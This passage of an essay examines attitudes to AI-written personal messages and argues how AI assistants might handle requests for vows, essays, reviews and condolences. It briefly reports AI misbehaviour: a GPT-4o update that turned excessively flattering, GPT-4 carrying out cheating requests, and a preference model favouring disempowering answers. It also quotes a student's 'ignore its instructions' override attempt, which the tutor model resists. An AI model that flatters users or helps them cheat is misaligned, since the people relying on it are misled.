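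Danielle Hass told the Associated Press that "everyone felt guilty" about AI-written personal messages, and that earlier experience with AI made no difference to the guilt. Zhu and Molnar found no significant link between how well people knew AI tools and what they thought of the sender. Molnar writes in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that frequent AI users were only slightly more lenient than others in the pair's later work.

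Several explanations could reconcile these results, and researchers could test each of them.

- *The task matters.* Experience may remove doubts about AI-written code but not about AI-written love letters. If so, the same people should become more relaxed about one and not the other as they use AI more.
- *The kind of experience matters.* Hass compared people who had and hadn't used AI, whereas Eriksson and colleagues asked whether people had tried the particular use they were judging. Years of making spreadsheets with AI may do nothing to make an AI-written apology feel normal. Researchers could compare people who have sent one with equally heavy AI users who haven't.
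- *Guilt and acceptance differ.* A man may decide that AI-written birthday messages are acceptable and still feel bad about sending one to his sister. Asking the same people about both would show whether acceptance rises while guilt stays the same.
- *Objectors avoid the experience.* People who think a use of AI is wrong are less likely to try it, so those who have tried it will be more accepting even if trying it changes nobody's mind.

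The last explanation can produce a large difference. Suppose that 50 of 100 people object to AI-written love letters, and that 20% of the objectors and 60% of the others try using AI to write one. Then 10 of the 40 people who try it object (25%), compared with 40 of the 60 who don't (67%). Trying it appears to have cut objections by more than half, although nobody has changed their mind.

There is good reason to suspect this happens. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people's moral opposition to AI predicted how little they would use it more than a year later. To measure how much experience changes people's views, researchers could randomly choose some people to write their personal messages with AI for a month, with the recipients' knowledge, and survey everyone before and afterwards.

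### What people revised and what they kept

People can also change their minds by thinking about particular cases. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that spread control among many people instead of leaving it to one company. AI is unpopular on both. When Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool for customising one's feed, its account soon became the second most blocked on the network.

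The interviewees considered seven uses of AI, such as expanding bullet points into a post, illustrating it, correcting its grammar and summarising other people's posts. One, whose default position was "AI bad!", said their viewpoint had "definitely changed" during the discussion because some of the uses seemed helpful. Another realised they were less opposed to AI than they had thought. A third worried that summaries would separate writers from their readers, but softened their view after realising that a summary could help someone understand why a topic was suddenly popular. Two others kept their general position, though one said the interview had clarified where they felt comfortable.

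Most interviewees' limits varied from case to case. One was happy for AI to shorten an announcement but not a post in which someone had "poured out [their] heart", because the shorter version wouldn't communicate the same thing.

The interviewees' objections also depended on different facts. One said that some of their opinions could change if AI used less energy, or if there were a fair way to get consent from the people whose work trains it and to pay them. Others minded AI less if it ran on a person's own computer instead of a large company's servers. Changes in the industry could meet these objections, but they wouldn't satisfy the interviewee who said of social media that "the point is people talking to each other". A chatbot that replied to someone's friends would still be taking that person's place in the conversation, even if it used less energy and was trained fairly.

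The interviews lasted an hour at most, and some people may have softened their views to seem reasonable to the researcher. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. But the interviewees changed their minds without using AI more, so an objection can weaken when someone thinks it through, not only when they get used to AI.

### Reasons to discount these reactions

Hass is glad that people feel guilty about using AI to write personal messages. "Guilt's purpose in this context is to show us our interpersonal wrongdoings," she told the Associated Press. But guilt can be mistaken, as when people feel guilty about resting while they are ill. There are at least four reasons to think that some reactions to AI are also mistaken.

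The first is novelty. In the late nineteenth century, some people took a typewritten personal letter as an insult, but hardly anyone does now. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, adds that much emotional writing already follows a script. If a chatbot can write a good condolence letter, that is partly because such letters have always been alike, and people may dislike being reminded of this.

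Second, people who write well may be defending their status, since their skill is worth less once everyone can produce fluent prose. This may be true of some professional writers, but it fits the wider public less well, because in Zhu and Molnar's study the people with the most status to defend used AI more. Participants with household incomes over $100,000 used it for messages on 2.8 days out of 14, compared with 1.9 days for those under $50,000. People with professional or doctoral degrees used it for messages about twice as often as people without a degree.

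Third, people may mistake effort for quality or virtue. They admire hard work even when it achieves nothing, so they may look down on an AI user whose work is just as good and whose shortcut harms no one.

Fourth, people's dislike of the companies behind AI may affect their view of every use of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, yet more of them expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Someone who is angry about data centres may call an AI-written birthday card wrong without having thought much about that particular use.

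#### What discounting can't show

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show whether it is true. If a man calls a restaurant's kitchen dirty because he hates the owner, his claim is weak evidence, but the kitchen may still be dirty, and someone would have to inspect it to find out.

With AI, that means asking who loses what. Chloe, the student nurse whose chatbot writes all her reflections, will have patients who rely on what she was supposed to learn. They would be worse off even if all her critics were snobs. A wife who forgives her husband because of an apology he didn't write loses the chance to decide based on what he himself understood. The arguments for discounting are more convincing when nobody can identify anyone who loses out, as with the man who writes poems with a chatbot and keeps them in a drawer.

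None of the four reasons explains every reaction either. Participants in the study by Hass and her colleagues felt as guilty when they imagined that a friend had secretly written their message as when they imagined that AI had, though getting a friend's help is not new and involves no technology company. The Prindle Institute essay also considers reused emotional writing. Someone who sends a new girlfriend an old love letter did the emotional work himself, but "not with the current recipient in mind". She could reasonably be hurt, even though he didn't use AI.

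In her essay, Oldemburgo de Mello asks whether it is reasonable to reject AI regardless of its consequences. The answer may depend on the objection. Someone who rejects all AI because it wastes energy or steals from artists is relying on factual claims, and ought to reconsider if those claims turn out to be false. Rejecting AI-written vows relies instead on a view of what vows are for, which no discovery about AI would refute.

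### Four tests of an intuition

Asking what would remove an objection helps to identify what it is about. The objection is about deception if it would disappear once the recipient knew exactly what the AI had done. It is about performance if it would disappear were the result just as good, and about novelty if it would disappear once everyone was used to AI. If it would disappear had a person given the same help, it is about something particular to AI, such as how companies train it.

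The table shows how the tests apply to four tasks when AI produces the substance of each. The answers are judgements based on the available evidence, and those about familiarity are the least certain.

| Task | Recipient knows | Equal quality | Familiarity | Human helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding vows | Remains | Remains | Probably remains | Remains |
| Illustration | Partly remains | Remains, but often weak | Unknown | Mostly disappears |
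| Coursework | Partly remains | Remains | May fade among students | Remains |
| Routine work email | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | Probably disappears | Disappears |

The objection to AI-written vows is the most likely to last. Hass told TechRadar that being open about using AI would probably reduce the sender's guilt, but that the sender might then feel guilty about disappointing the other person. A bride could be just as disappointed to know that her husband's vows came from his brother. She would object that her husband didn't do the thinking, and people objected to that long before AI.

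The human-helper test has a different result for illustration. Nobody minds if a cookbook writer hires someone to draw the cover, so the objection can't be that she didn't draw it herself. People may object because the image generator was trained on the work of artists who never agreed to it, or because an illustrator lost a commission. Failing the test doesn't make these objections prejudices, since the artists are complaining about something that happened to them. It does mean that getting artists' consent and paying them could resolve much of the complaint. Attitudes also depend on how much AI replaces. In the YouGov survey, 63% of Americans accepted AI-generated visual effects in films, but only 14% accepted replacing all the actors.

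*Coursework* shows a weakness in the familiarity test. British students have become more willing to accept unedited AI text in assessed work, and they may eventually see nothing wrong with it. But a student who skips an exercise doesn't learn what it teaches, however normal skipping becomes. If she tells her teacher, she is no longer deceiving anyone, but she still doesn't learn the material, just as she wouldn't if she paid another student to write the essay.

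There is little reason to object to AI writing a *routine work email* if the email is accurate. Managers have let secretaries write their letters for generations, and few recipients felt wronged. The 52% of Americans who wouldn't consider having AI write an email may have had more personal messages in mind, or may prefer to write their own. A note to a bereaved colleague is also a work email, but the tests would give much the same result for it as for a condolence letter to a friend.

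Passing all four tests doesn't prove that an objection is right. People have kept plenty of prejudices through openness and long acquaintance.

### Outside Britain and the United States

The answers could differ in other countries. Claessens and colleagues' participants were British, and Zhu and Molnar's were American. Molnar told Dolan that he would like to collect data elsewhere. Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed 20 people living in the United States, Canada, India, Germany and Britain, far too few to compare the five countries.

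In one of the few comparisons between countries, Earp and colleagues found that using AI increased the blame for a harmful post among British participants, but not detectably among American or Chinese participants.

Customs about getting help from other people also vary. Professional scribes on Mexico City's Plaza de Santo Domingo have long written love letters for paying customers. Someone who grew up with that custom might object less to asking a chatbot for one, or might think that explaining one's feelings to a scribe takes more courage than typing a prompt. Surveys of British and American adults can't show which view such a person would take.

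## What AI assistants should do with such requests

A scribe on the Plaza de Santo Domingo can ask a customer what he wants to say before writing a love letter for him. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can also ask, or it can write the whole letter in seconds. What it does depends partly on its developer's rules and partly on the product's design.

### What developers ask of their models

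OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The rules described here date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes since then concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. The model should ask what tone she wants and whether there are memories or qualities of his she would like to mention. OpenAI marks an immediate, generic card as a violation because it wouldn't get the user very far, so the rule is about writing a useful card, not about what the husband is owed. The rule is only a guideline, the weakest kind in the document. If she replies that anything will do, the model can write the generic card.

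OpenAI doesn't want its models to moralise. They must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and a model that is asked for a tobacco company's business plan violates this rule if it raises ethical questions first. But a model may briefly point out that a request conflicts with the user's own long-term goals, and OpenAI tells it to assume that those goals include learning. In one example, a user who is saving for a house wants to resign the next day, and the model mentions the house before drafting the resignation letter. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision.

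*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model to have. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse doing so on reflection. A shopkeeper who gets a working spreadsheet may be glad never to learn the formulas. Chloe, the student nurse whose chatbot writes her reflections, might regret not writing them herself once she is on her first ward. The test is sensible, but it requires the model to guess what someone will think later.

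#### Honest with the user, misleading to the recipient

A model's duty not to lie when it speaks for itself is different from its duty when it writes for someone else. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him. OpenAI forbids the model to reassure him with a white lie. If he then asks for a letter that says "I have thought about nothing else for a week", he is the one making the claim, and only he knows whether it is true.

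Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for statements that a speaker doesn't make sincerely. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the examples of playing devil's advocate and speaking as another character. A letter in the man's name is similar, because he and the model both know that the model isn't speaking for itself. But his girlfriend isn't part of that conversation, and the model can be honest with him while helping him deceive her. Whether it should help therefore depends on how the letter might affect her, rather than on the rule against lying. Anthropic likewise treats honesty and weighing possible harms as two parts of Claude's ethics.

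OpenAI says that by default its models should not mislead third parties either, although a user or developer can explicitly tell them to. The Valentine's card shows that OpenAI doesn't read this rule strictly. A strict reading would rule out a good deal of ghostwriting, since few people who ask for a love letter also ask the model to mislead anyone.

Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own rules, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited flattery. OpenAI has since released its own test suite, described by Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 carried out nearly every request to cheat in the die task,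 so a model might carry out a dishonest request without hesitating, even when hesitating would be reasonable.

### What companies build into their products

Companies can also influence how people use an assistant before they make a request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released study modes that guide students with questions and hints instead of giving them finished answers. The evidence on AI tutors supports this approach. But study modes are optional, so the students who choose them already want to learn, and anyone who just wants a finished essay can leave them off.

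A school can make this choice for a student. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up the model as an algebra tutor that must not give full solutions. A 14-year-old tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. This seems better than letting the model decide what counts as cheating, since the school knows what the exercise is for.

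OpenAI's *Write an anniversary message* offers prompts that open ChatGPT with instructions already filled in. One tells the model to invite, but not require, the user to share a real memory or something they appreciate about the recipient, and not to invent memories or milestones. Another asks for a smoother, shorter or more heartfelt version of the user's own draft, with no added promises or details.

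The ban on invented memories matters because a man who sends his wife a chatbot's sentence about a picnic that never happened has made a false claim that she can check. But users don't have to supply a memory, so someone who enters only "my wife, ten years" will still get a complete message, and with so little detail it will almost inevitably be generic. The page also promotes ChatGPT for the kind of message that participants in experiments judged most harshly.

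### People who regretted sending AI's words

The best evidence on what happens after people send such messages comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models classified and summarised the conversations, so the phrases in the paper are illustrative and not exact quotations.

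Researchers looked for conversations in which AI might lead people to believe something false, adopt judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. In the third category, people largely handed over actions that involved their values, most often through "complete scripting". In some conversations, users asked for one romantic message after another over 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. Users appeared to send the messages as written and come back for the next one.

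In about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. They made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Many of the messages led to arguments, rejection or the other person blocking the sender.

These cases belong to a larger group. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). Sharma and colleagues found some 13,000 conversations in which people had handed over such actions to at least a moderate degree, so roughly one in fifty of those showed signs of regret or something like it. Not all involved personal messages, since the category also includes decisions about careers and money.

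Sharma and colleagues point out that the true share could be much higher, because their method only detects regret that a person expresses in the same conversation. People who come to regret a message later rarely go back to tell the chatbot. But people who are happy with how a message turned out have even less reason to report it, and some of those who complained may have regretted the result more than having used AI. A man whose ex blocks him might also wish he hadn't sent a message he wrote himself. The study had no comparison group of people who did their own writing, so it shows that this kind of regret happens but not how much of it AI causes.

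Many of the messages in the study also came from quarrels, break-ups and the early stages of dating, where a badly judged sentence can do immediate damage. These situations differ from writing a single anniversary card, and the study offers no evidence that people regret AI-written birthday greetings.

#### What users reward

Developers can't rely on users' ratings to discourage such help. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential to disempower people got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A model trained to win approval may therefore learn to keep giving such help. In a test with artificial prompts, a preference model (a system that scores possible answers during training) sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, even though its developers had trained it to favour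 helpful, honest and harmless ones.

The researchers also consider a less worrying interpretation, that people may like to hand over decisions, as they do to lawyers and travel agents, and still be content a year later. To find out, someone would have to ask the same users for a rating right away and again after the recipient replied.

The ratings also don't show how people would react to a brief word of caution. They may dislike a lecture but welcome a single useful sentence. A developer could test this by adding a one-sentence caution to a random half of the drafts, then asking users a month later whether they had sent the message and were glad they had.

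### Five possible responses

Suppose Daniel missed his sister's graduation and asks an assistant to write her an apology. It could respond in five ways, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. *Write it*: the assistant produces a complete apology from the request alone.
2. *Ask for his details first*: it asks what happened and what the day meant to her, then writes the apology.
3. *Offer to edit instead*: it suggests that he write a few rough sentences for it to improve.
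4. *Mention what she may expect*: it points out that she may want to hear this in his own words, and leaves the decision to him.
5. *Decline*: it won't write the apology, though it may help him think about what to say.

The order is approximate. Daniel can read a remark below a finished draft in three seconds, while writing rough sentences may take him ten minutes. But some people will find a comment on their conduct more intrusive than a request to do some work. An assistant can also combine the responses, for example by asking for details and adding the remark only if he has none to give.

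The assistant can't tell whether Daniel is lazy, dyslexic or afraid of making things worse, but it doesn't need to know that to ask him for details. To answer, he has to think about what his sister missed, which is much of what an apology is meant to show. His answer will also make the apology better, so he has a reason to reply even if he doesn't care about the ethics.

Asking Daniel for details doesn't solve everything. Real details will make his sister more likely to believe that he wrote the apology alone. And the question only makes him think if the assistant doesn't already know the answer. An assistant with access to his email and past conversations could find the graduation date, the name of the restaurant and the message his sister sent that night, and work them in. The apology would then look more thoughtful than a generic one he had to personalise, but take less thought from him.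 For messages of this kind, the assistant would do better to ask Daniel what he remembers, even when it could look it up.

### Whether the assistant should step in at all

AI assistants have two main reasons to do more than write what people ask for. The recipient may have an interest in the message that the user is overlooking, and the user may come to regret it. The usual objection is *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, but this applies only to the second reason. A printer who refuses to forge concert tickets isn't being paternalistic towards his customer, because he is protecting the people at the concert.

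A small intervention can be justified even to prevent regret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 people who ask for a certain kind of message would regret sending it, and that one sentence of caution would stop one of the two. The sentence is worth adding if helping that person matters more than mildly irritating the other 99. That is probably true for an angry message to a former husband, but certainly not for a thank-you note about a pair of socks. An assistant should therefore save its cautions for messages that could do lasting damage. It should probably also give the caution only once, since the irritation adds up.

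#### Disagreement among users

People disagree about which uses of AI are wrong, as the two views of Sarah Roth's wedding toast showed. A friend who refuses to write someone's toast affects one wedding, but a company that trains its model to refuse imposes one opinion on millions of people, many of whom have thought about the matter and disagree.

Writing everything on request also affects customs, because it makes AI-written messages effortless and therefore common. But refusing restricts people more, since someone who gets a finished toast can still throw it away, while someone who is refused doesn't get one. Disagreement is therefore a good reason not to refuse, but a weak reason not to ask a question.

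#### People who need the help most

A refusal does the most harm to people who have trouble writing. If an assistant won't write condolence letters, a confident writer can write one in twenty minutes, but someone who has had a stroke or is writing in a third language may be unable to send one.

An assistant can partly address this objection by offering to edit, since a few misspelled phrases or a dictated memory are enough to start from. But some people find even that hard, and they should be able to skip the question without disclosing a disability or giving any other reason. Careless people could then skip it too, which seems an acceptable drawback.

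#### What the model doesn't know

The assistant sees only a sentence or two, written by one of the people involved. A request for wedding vows may come from a groom, a novelist writing a wedding scene, or a couple who have agreed to use AI together. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is unclear, and never to ask about someone's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse.

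This objection is a strong argument against refusing on suspicion, but a weaker one against asking questions that the assistant needs answered to do the job, which the novelist can answer as easily as the groom. The assistant can also make its remarks conditional. Saying "If she's expecting you to write these yourself, you may want to start from your own notes" does no harm to a couple who have agreed otherwise.

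Refusing also achieves little when the user can easily switch to another chatbot. The second chatbot may write the message without asking any questions, and the result may be more generic than if the first had helped. So the case for refusing is strong only when the text itself would wrong somebody and the user has made that clear.

### Five requests

#### Wedding vows

A groom asks an AI assistant for wedding vows and gives only his fiancée's name. The main value at stake is the care that vows are supposed to show her. She also has an interest in not being misled about who wrote them. The groom could lose a chance to work out what he is promising by writing the vows himself.

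When a man asks an AI assistant to write his wedding vows, it should ask what he wants to promise and what he remembers about the couple's time together, then help him arrange his answers. If he says he can't think of anything and wants the whole text, the assistant should mention once that his partner may expect the words to be his. If he still wants the vows, it should write them without inventing any memories. Declining would be wrong, since the couple may have agreed to this.

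The evidence that people mind AI-written vows is fairly firm, at least in Britain, and they would probably still object if the groom were open about the help, the AI were better, or the helper were human. The evidence for this particular response is much weaker. No experiment described so far has tested whether a bride is less disappointed by vows that AI assembled from her husband's answers than by vows it wrote alone. It is reasonable to expect that she would be, because he had to give her some thought to answer the questions.

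#### A graded essay

When a student pastes in an assignment sheet and asks for 1,500 words, her own learning and fairness to her classmates are at stake. Her teacher has an interest in knowing what she can actually do, and if she is training for a job like nursing, so do the people she will care for.

The assistant rarely knows the rules of the course, and the student may not know them either. It could offer to help her find an argument, question her about her evidence and comment on a draft. She would then get help with her own text instead of a finished one, which fits OpenAI's assumption that users want to learn. There is moderately good evidence that people learn better from guidance than from finished answers, although few studies have measured this.

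Whether an assistant should refuse to write an essay depends on what the user reveals. A request that comes without an assignment sheet could be from a teacher who needs a model answer, so the assistant should write the essay. If a student says that her course bans AI and that she means to submit the text as her own, the assistant should decline to write it but still offer feedback that the rules allow. Similarly, in OpenAI's example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model refuses to help with the forgery but offers help with the claim.

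The case for declining is an ethical argument about deceiving the teacher. There is little evidence that declining would reduce cheating, and the student could leave out the incriminating sentence next time. Schools can do more to reduce cheating by setting up their own tutoring tools and changing what they assess.

#### A condolence email from an institution

After a student dies, a dean asks an AI assistant to write an email to everyone at the college. Readers need accurate information and want some sign that the people in charge have taken the death seriously. The family has an interest in privacy and in a true description of their son.

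A dean's email about a student's death differs from a letter to a bereaved friend because readers don't expect the dean to have written it alone. As with a president's speech, they expect the dean to stand behind the words. They can still be hurt by an email that could have been about anybody. The assistant should ask for the facts, including what the family has agreed to share and what support is available, and then write the email, leaving a marked gap for a detail from someone who knew the student. It shouldn't fill that gap with a stock phrase like "a beloved member of our community", which might be untrue.

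The evidence for this answer is only indirect. Customers in Kirk and Givi's experiments disliked heartfelt marketing messages written by AI, but reactions to a shop's thank-you for buying weights are a poor guide to how a college in mourning would react to the dean's email. Its readers may well be harsher. A dean who worries about that could have a colleague write the email and use AI to check it. If the email is for the dead student's room-mate alone, it is a personal letter, and the assistant should begin by asking what the dean knows about him.

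#### A review of a product the user has never tried

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write a five-star kettle review in the voice of a satisfied customer, but says he has never owned the kettle. Shoppers have an interest in the truth because they will rely on the review when spending their money, and honest sellers lose business to sellers who pay for praise.

The assistant should decline to write the fake kettle review, and this is the firmest of the five answers. A false review would mislead shoppers just as much if the user's cousin wrote it, so the answer doesn't depend on surveys of how people feel about AI. Posting fake reviews can also be illegal. The assistant can offer something honest instead, such as a comparison of the kettle's published specifications that isn't presented as an owner's review.

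A request for a review is harder to handle when the user doesn't say whether he has used the kettle. The assistant should ask how long he has had it and what he likes about it, since it needs those details to write a good review. A real owner can answer quickly. If he replies "make something up", the assistant learns that the review would be fake without having to accuse him of anything. Some people will lie, and the assistant will unknowingly help them. Catching those lies is a job for the shop that publishes the review, which can check whether the reviewer bought the kettle.

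#### A peer review

Dr Osei uploads a manuscript that a journal has sent her and asks an AI assistant to write the referee's report. The editor and the authors have an interest in getting her own judgement, and the authors also have an interest in keeping their unpublished work confidential.

The assistant should ask for her own assessment and help her express it. If she hasn't formed one, it can suggest points to check, such as whether the sample supports the main conclusion, but it shouldn't write a verdict in the voice of an expert who has read the paper. It should also mention that most publishers forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to consumer AI tools, so that she doesn't upload the next one. If she says she doesn't intend to read the manuscript and wants a report to submit as her own, the assistant should decline.

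IOP Publishing's survey gives reasonably firm evidence that most physical scientists would be unhappy with an AI-written peer review, and confidentiality rules are a further reason for an assistant not to write one. Scientists' views and the rules could both change if journals openly ask for AI reports and provide secure tools.

An assistant could confuse Dr Osei with an author who uploads her own paper and wants harsh criticism before submitting it. Suggesting points to check would help either of them. The assistant would only cause a problem by writing the finished report in a reviewer's voice.

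### Offers nobody asked for

In the cases so far, the user asked for help first. Unrequested offers are different because the person may have been about to write the message without AI. Examples include an email program that displays a "write a reply" button under a message from someone's grandmother, and an assistant that notices an anniversary in a calendar and proposes a love letter.

The arguments against stepping in mostly don't apply when a company is deciding whether to suggest AI unprompted. A company that doesn't suggest AI for a love letter isn't overriding anyone's choice, because people can still ask for one. An unprompted offer also reaches people who had never considered using AI, and it implies that doing so is normal. Some recipients of these letters will disagree, and the sender may not find out until later.

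People also tend to accept a finished draft. In Röttger and colleagues' study, participants left most of their AI-written paragraphs unedited. If people treat a suggested reply to their grandmother the same way, most will send it unchanged, though she might have preferred something shorter and clumsier that they wrote themselves.

Companies have commercial reasons to make such offers anyway. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company when they talk with users, but that rule doesn't cover a web page that invites people to have ChatGPT draft their anniversary messages.

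The best argument for unprompted offers is that people who would benefit may not know that help exists. Someone who has avoided writing letters all her life because of her spelling might be delighted to discover that an assistant can correct it. She could learn this from an offer to fix the spelling in something she has written, which would leave the wording to her. A calendar app can likewise remind a husband of his anniversary and offer to save a note, in his own words, about something he remembers from the year.

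So it makes sense for an assistant to be more careful about offering to write a message than about writing one when asked. It can reasonably offer a full draft of a meeting request or a parcel complaint. For an apology, a love letter or a condolence message, it should offer no more than a reminder or a correction unless the user asks it to write the text. It should never send such a message on its own initiative. OpenAI already rules that out. When a user is having difficulties with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must not contact the colleague itself.

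This recommendation rests more on the argument about choice than on direct evidence. An email company could test it by showing the "write a reply" button under family messages to a random half of its users, then asking both the senders and their relatives a month later how they felt about the messages. The company would need the relatives' consent and would have to tell them which messages AI had written.
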